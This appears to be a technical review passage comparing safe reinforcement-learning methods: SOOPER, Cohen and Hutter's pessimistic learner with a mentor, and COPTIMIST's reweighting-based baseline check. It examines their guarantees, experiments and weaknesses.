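The uncertainty penalty in the proof is too large for practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state dimensions, costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, the penalty multiplies the model's uncertainty by 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step, a hundredth of the noise, would add 297 to a total discounted cost that can't exceed 100.

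### Results on a real car

The tested version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, and this measure has no proven error bound. The experiments also use a penalty whose size was set by hand. Many of the costs jump from 0 to 1 when a robot touches an obstacle or enters a forbidden zone, which violates the assumption that costs change gradually.

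In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on slightly wrong dynamics and let SOOPER continue on the correct ones. SOOPER still met the constraint in every task and performed at least as well as any other method that met it. It also worked with camera images and with a prior policy trained only on two million recorded steps.

SOOPER then had to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Results were similar in another experiment, where the prior policy came from about ten minutes of driving data.

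Further simulations tested how much the method depends on its parts. When the simulated episodes didn't end at a failed check, the learner kept relying on the prior policy. Random disturbances of up to an eighth of the controls' full range didn't lead to violations, although the theory doesn't cover them. This suggests that a cautious prior policy can make up for some errors in the model, so the results are weak evidence of how good the model's error estimates are.

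### A Bayesian version with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter apply the worst-case idea to almost arbitrary environments. Their learner assigns a probability to each of many possible world models and updates it with evidence. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across these models. Such a learner would normally never try anything new, for the same reason that a robust planner in the plant would keep using the usual recipe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it defer to a mentor, such as a human or a known safe policy, and learn from what happens. Under an assumption about the class of models, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened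 before. They also prove that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that it defers falls to zero. The learner is an idealisation. If its models include every environment that a computer program could simulate, no program can calculate the exact probabilities or the best policy.

### Reweighting past episodes

Daoudi and colleagues doubted that a provably good model is possible in large environments. They evaluate a new policy by reweighting episodes from other policies. Suppose the plant chose the new recipe at random for 20% of 1,000 batches. The 200 new batches averaged 0.72 and the 800 usual ones averaged 0.6. To evaluate a policy that uses the new recipe half the time, the plant counts each new batch $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times and each usual batch $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times. The weighted average is 0.66, which is correctly halfway between 0.6 and 0.72.

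The same method works for long episodes. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{q(\tau \mid \pi)}{q(\tau \mid \pi')} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi'_h(a_h \mid s_h)} .$$

The learner can compute the weights from its own action probabilities alone. An advantage over the earlier methods is that the weights are still correct if humidity affects the batches but the plant doesn't record it, provided that the learner picked the recipes with the probabilities it recorded.

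Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, pools the data from all past policies. In episode $k$, its estimate for policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat J_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\min\{C,\omega_j\}\,f(\tau_j), \qquad \omega_j = \frac{q(\tau_j \mid \pi)}{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{l=1}^{k-1} q(\tau_j \mid \pi_l)},$$

where $f(\tau_j)$ is the total reward of episode $j$. Pooling keeps the weights moderate. If the learner has already run a policy in a tenth of its episodes, no weight for that policy can exceed 10.

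The cap $C$ stops a few episodes with huge weights from dominating the average. If total rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the estimate on average, so the bias is in the safe direction. The cap rises as data accumulate, so this bias disappears over time.

### How far the data reach

The confidence term depends on $D$, the average squared weight, which measures how different the candidate is from the mixture of past policies. $D$ is 1 if they behave identically. In the best case that the theory covers, the error is at most

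$$b_k(\pi) = \left(\sqrt2+\tfrac43\right) f_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{D\ln(1/\delta)}{k-1}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. For rewards of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.001$, a margin of 0.1 takes about 5,200 episodes when $D = 1$ and 104,000 when $D = 20$.

Daoudi and colleagues use the same margin in both directions, but their theorem gives a smaller constant, $\sqrt2+\frac13$, for the lower bound on a policy's value, which is the only bound a safety check needs. With this constant, 2,100 episodes are enough instead of 5,200.

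$D$ grows quickly with the length of an episode. If past policies chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 300 steps, and the candidate chooses one of them 55% of the time, $D$ is about 20. At 60%, $D$ is about 129,000 and the data are useless.

COPTIMIST's experiments avoid this by moving the randomness to the start of the episode. The learner draws the policy's parameters once from a normal distribution and then follows that policy to the end, so the weight depends only on the draw, not on the episode's length. But learning about a distant distribution is still hard. If all data come from one normal distribution, $D$ is 2.7 for a candidate whose mean is one standard deviation away, 55 at two, and about 8,100 at three.

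### The check and its guarantee

At the start of each episode, COPTIMIST picks the policy with the highest $\hat J_k(\pi)+b_k(\pi)$ and runs it only if

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(\hat J_k(\pi_l)-b_k(\pi_l)\right) \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b),$$

where $J(\pi_b)$ is the baseline's value. Otherwise it runs the baseline. This is the cumulative condition of CUCB-VI with reweighted estimates in place of pessimistic values from a model. The learner re-evaluates all past policies with the latest data.

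The guarantee requires every policy the learner might choose to overlap with every possible mixture of earlier policies, so that $D$ has a finite limit $v$. The plant usually violates this requirement because its baseline never picks the new recipe, so a policy that always picks it has no overlap with the baseline and no batches to reweight. The designers can ensure overlap by allowing only policies with enough randomness.

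A finite limit can still be far too large to be useful. In Daoudi and colleagues' gridworld test, the policy distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and means between −5 and 5. The distributions with means of −5 and 5 overlap, but $D$ between them is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

Under the overlap assumption, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt K+\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha J(\pi_b)\left(\alpha J(\pi_b)+\Delta_0\right)},$$

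if we leave out logarithms and the factors that depend on $v$, the reward scale and the number of policy parameters. The second term has the same form as in tabular MDPs, with no dependence on the number of states. In its place is $v$, which appears squared in the theorem, although the proof seems to give only its first power. The best policy in this comparison is the best one in the chosen class, which may be far from the best possible.

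The safety proof also has a weak point when the class contains infinitely many policies. It uses an error bound that holds for a policy fixed in advance, but the learner picks its policy after seeing the data. The bound should therefore hold for all candidate policies at once. For a finite class, the proof ensures this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of policies. The same correction seems to work for COPTIMIST 2, a variant that searches a finite grid that becomes finer over time.

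### Gridworld and MountainCar

The gridworld resembled the one in CUCB-VI's own test, but with a goal worth 0.5, a trap worth −1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Neither COPTIMIST nor CUCB-VI violated the condition over five runs, and CUCB-VI had lower regret. Daoudi and colleagues expected this, since model-based methods usually do better in small finite environments. COPTIMIST did worse despite a large advantage, since its designers had built the solution into its policy class, where policies differed only in how often they took the optimal action. The trap's negative reward also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that total rewards are never negative.

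In the second test, Continuous MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Episodes lasted 300 steps, the baseline had a value of 17, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the floor was 8.5. COPTIMIST never violated the condition and eventually performed almost as well as the unconstrained version, which learned faster but violated the condition for some time.

To get this result, the researchers limited the confidence term to 20. With a limit of 100, the term was still at its maximum after 5,000 episodes, and the learner found good policies but rarely ran them. A new policy with an estimated value of 0 counts as −100 under that limit, and the learner needs about 13 baseline episodes to make up for one trial. With the limit at 20, the same policy counts as −20, and the learner needs between three and four baseline episodes.

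No proof supports the limit of 20. An error larger than 20 would go unnoticed, so the theorem no longer applies. The test also used $\delta = 0.2$, so even the unmodified guarantee would have allowed a 20% chance of failure. If total rewards were non-negative, the learner could instead safely raise every negative lower bound to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each trial of an unknown policy would then need just one baseline episode.

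### The deep-learning version

COPTIMIST doesn't scale to policies with thousands of parameters. The search for the most optimistic policy becomes too hard, $D$ may be impossible to compute, and policies overlap too little. Daoudi and colleagues therefore propose a general scheme that combines any learning algorithm with a separate method for evaluating its policies.

They use fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it trains a function such as a neural network to predict the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the candidate policy's next action. A learner can use the same kind of regression in a linear MDP, but fitted Q-evaluation doesn't assume that the values are linear in known features.

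Uncertainty is measured in two ways. Bootstrapping repeats the evaluation on many datasets drawn with replacement from the original one and takes a low percentile of the results. The ensemble method trains several networks on random subsets of the data and subtracts $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of their outputs from the average output.

One test of bootstrapping used DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. Ordinary DQN performed far below the baseline at first. The conservative version stayed close to the baseline, reached the maximum reward and lost little performance overall.

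The experiments on the simulated running robots Cheetah and Hopper used an ensemble of five networks with $\alpha = 0.2$. The networks tended to overestimate values, so the check adds a safety margin by replacing $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha_r\alpha$, where $\alpha_r$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_r = 0.5$, for example, the learner has to show 90% of the baseline's value instead of 80%. The check also compares its cautious estimates with an optimistic estimate of the baseline. Even so, the paper reports safe behaviour only most of the time. The multiple $\lambda$ was 5 for Cheetah but 1 for Hopper, which needed more exploration, so $\lambda$ was chosen to permit learning and can't also serve as a measure of confidence.

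Each of the three tasks used three runs. The baselines were half-trained versions of the same learners, and their data helped the conservative learners improve faster. A hand-written rule might provide less useful data as a baseline.

This version has no safety guarantee, because the bootstrap intervals are valid only in the limit of unlimited data and the ensemble again has no proven confidence level.

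### Comparing the approaches

| Method | What the designers must supply | What the proof covers | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageDynX, by Prajapat and colleagues | A kernel, a norm bound, limits on rates of change and noise, a safe set | State and control limits at every step, a near-optimal policy in finite time | No violations by the simulated drone and car, with 15 sampled models |
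| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | Similar smoothness limits and a safe prior policy | Expected cost within the budget in every episode, a regret bound | Costs within the limit in simulation and on a real car, with neural networks |
| COPTIMIST, by Daoudi and colleagues | A baseline and a class of overlapping policies | The cumulative floor on reward, a regret bound | No violations in two tasks, one with a clipped confidence term |
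| Deep-learning version of COPTIMIST | A baseline, an evaluation method and hand-set safety margins | Nothing with finite data | Close to the baseline on CartPole, safe most of the time on Cheetah and Hopper |

The number of runs limits what the last column can show. If a method has no violations in three independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. This bound is 45% for five runs and 26% for ten. A guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ is much stronger than any of these, but only if its assumptions hold.

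Designers can also check the overlap assumption before the first episode, because overlap depends on the policies' own action probabilities, but the data can't confirm smoothness, which is a property of the environment. However, a smooth model lets the learner evaluate a policy very different from any it has run, while reweighting limits it to small changes from earlier policies. A smooth model is a better fit for a robot with well-understood mechanics. Reweighting may be better for a plant whose operators want to tune two or three settings of an existing recipe and can vary them at random.
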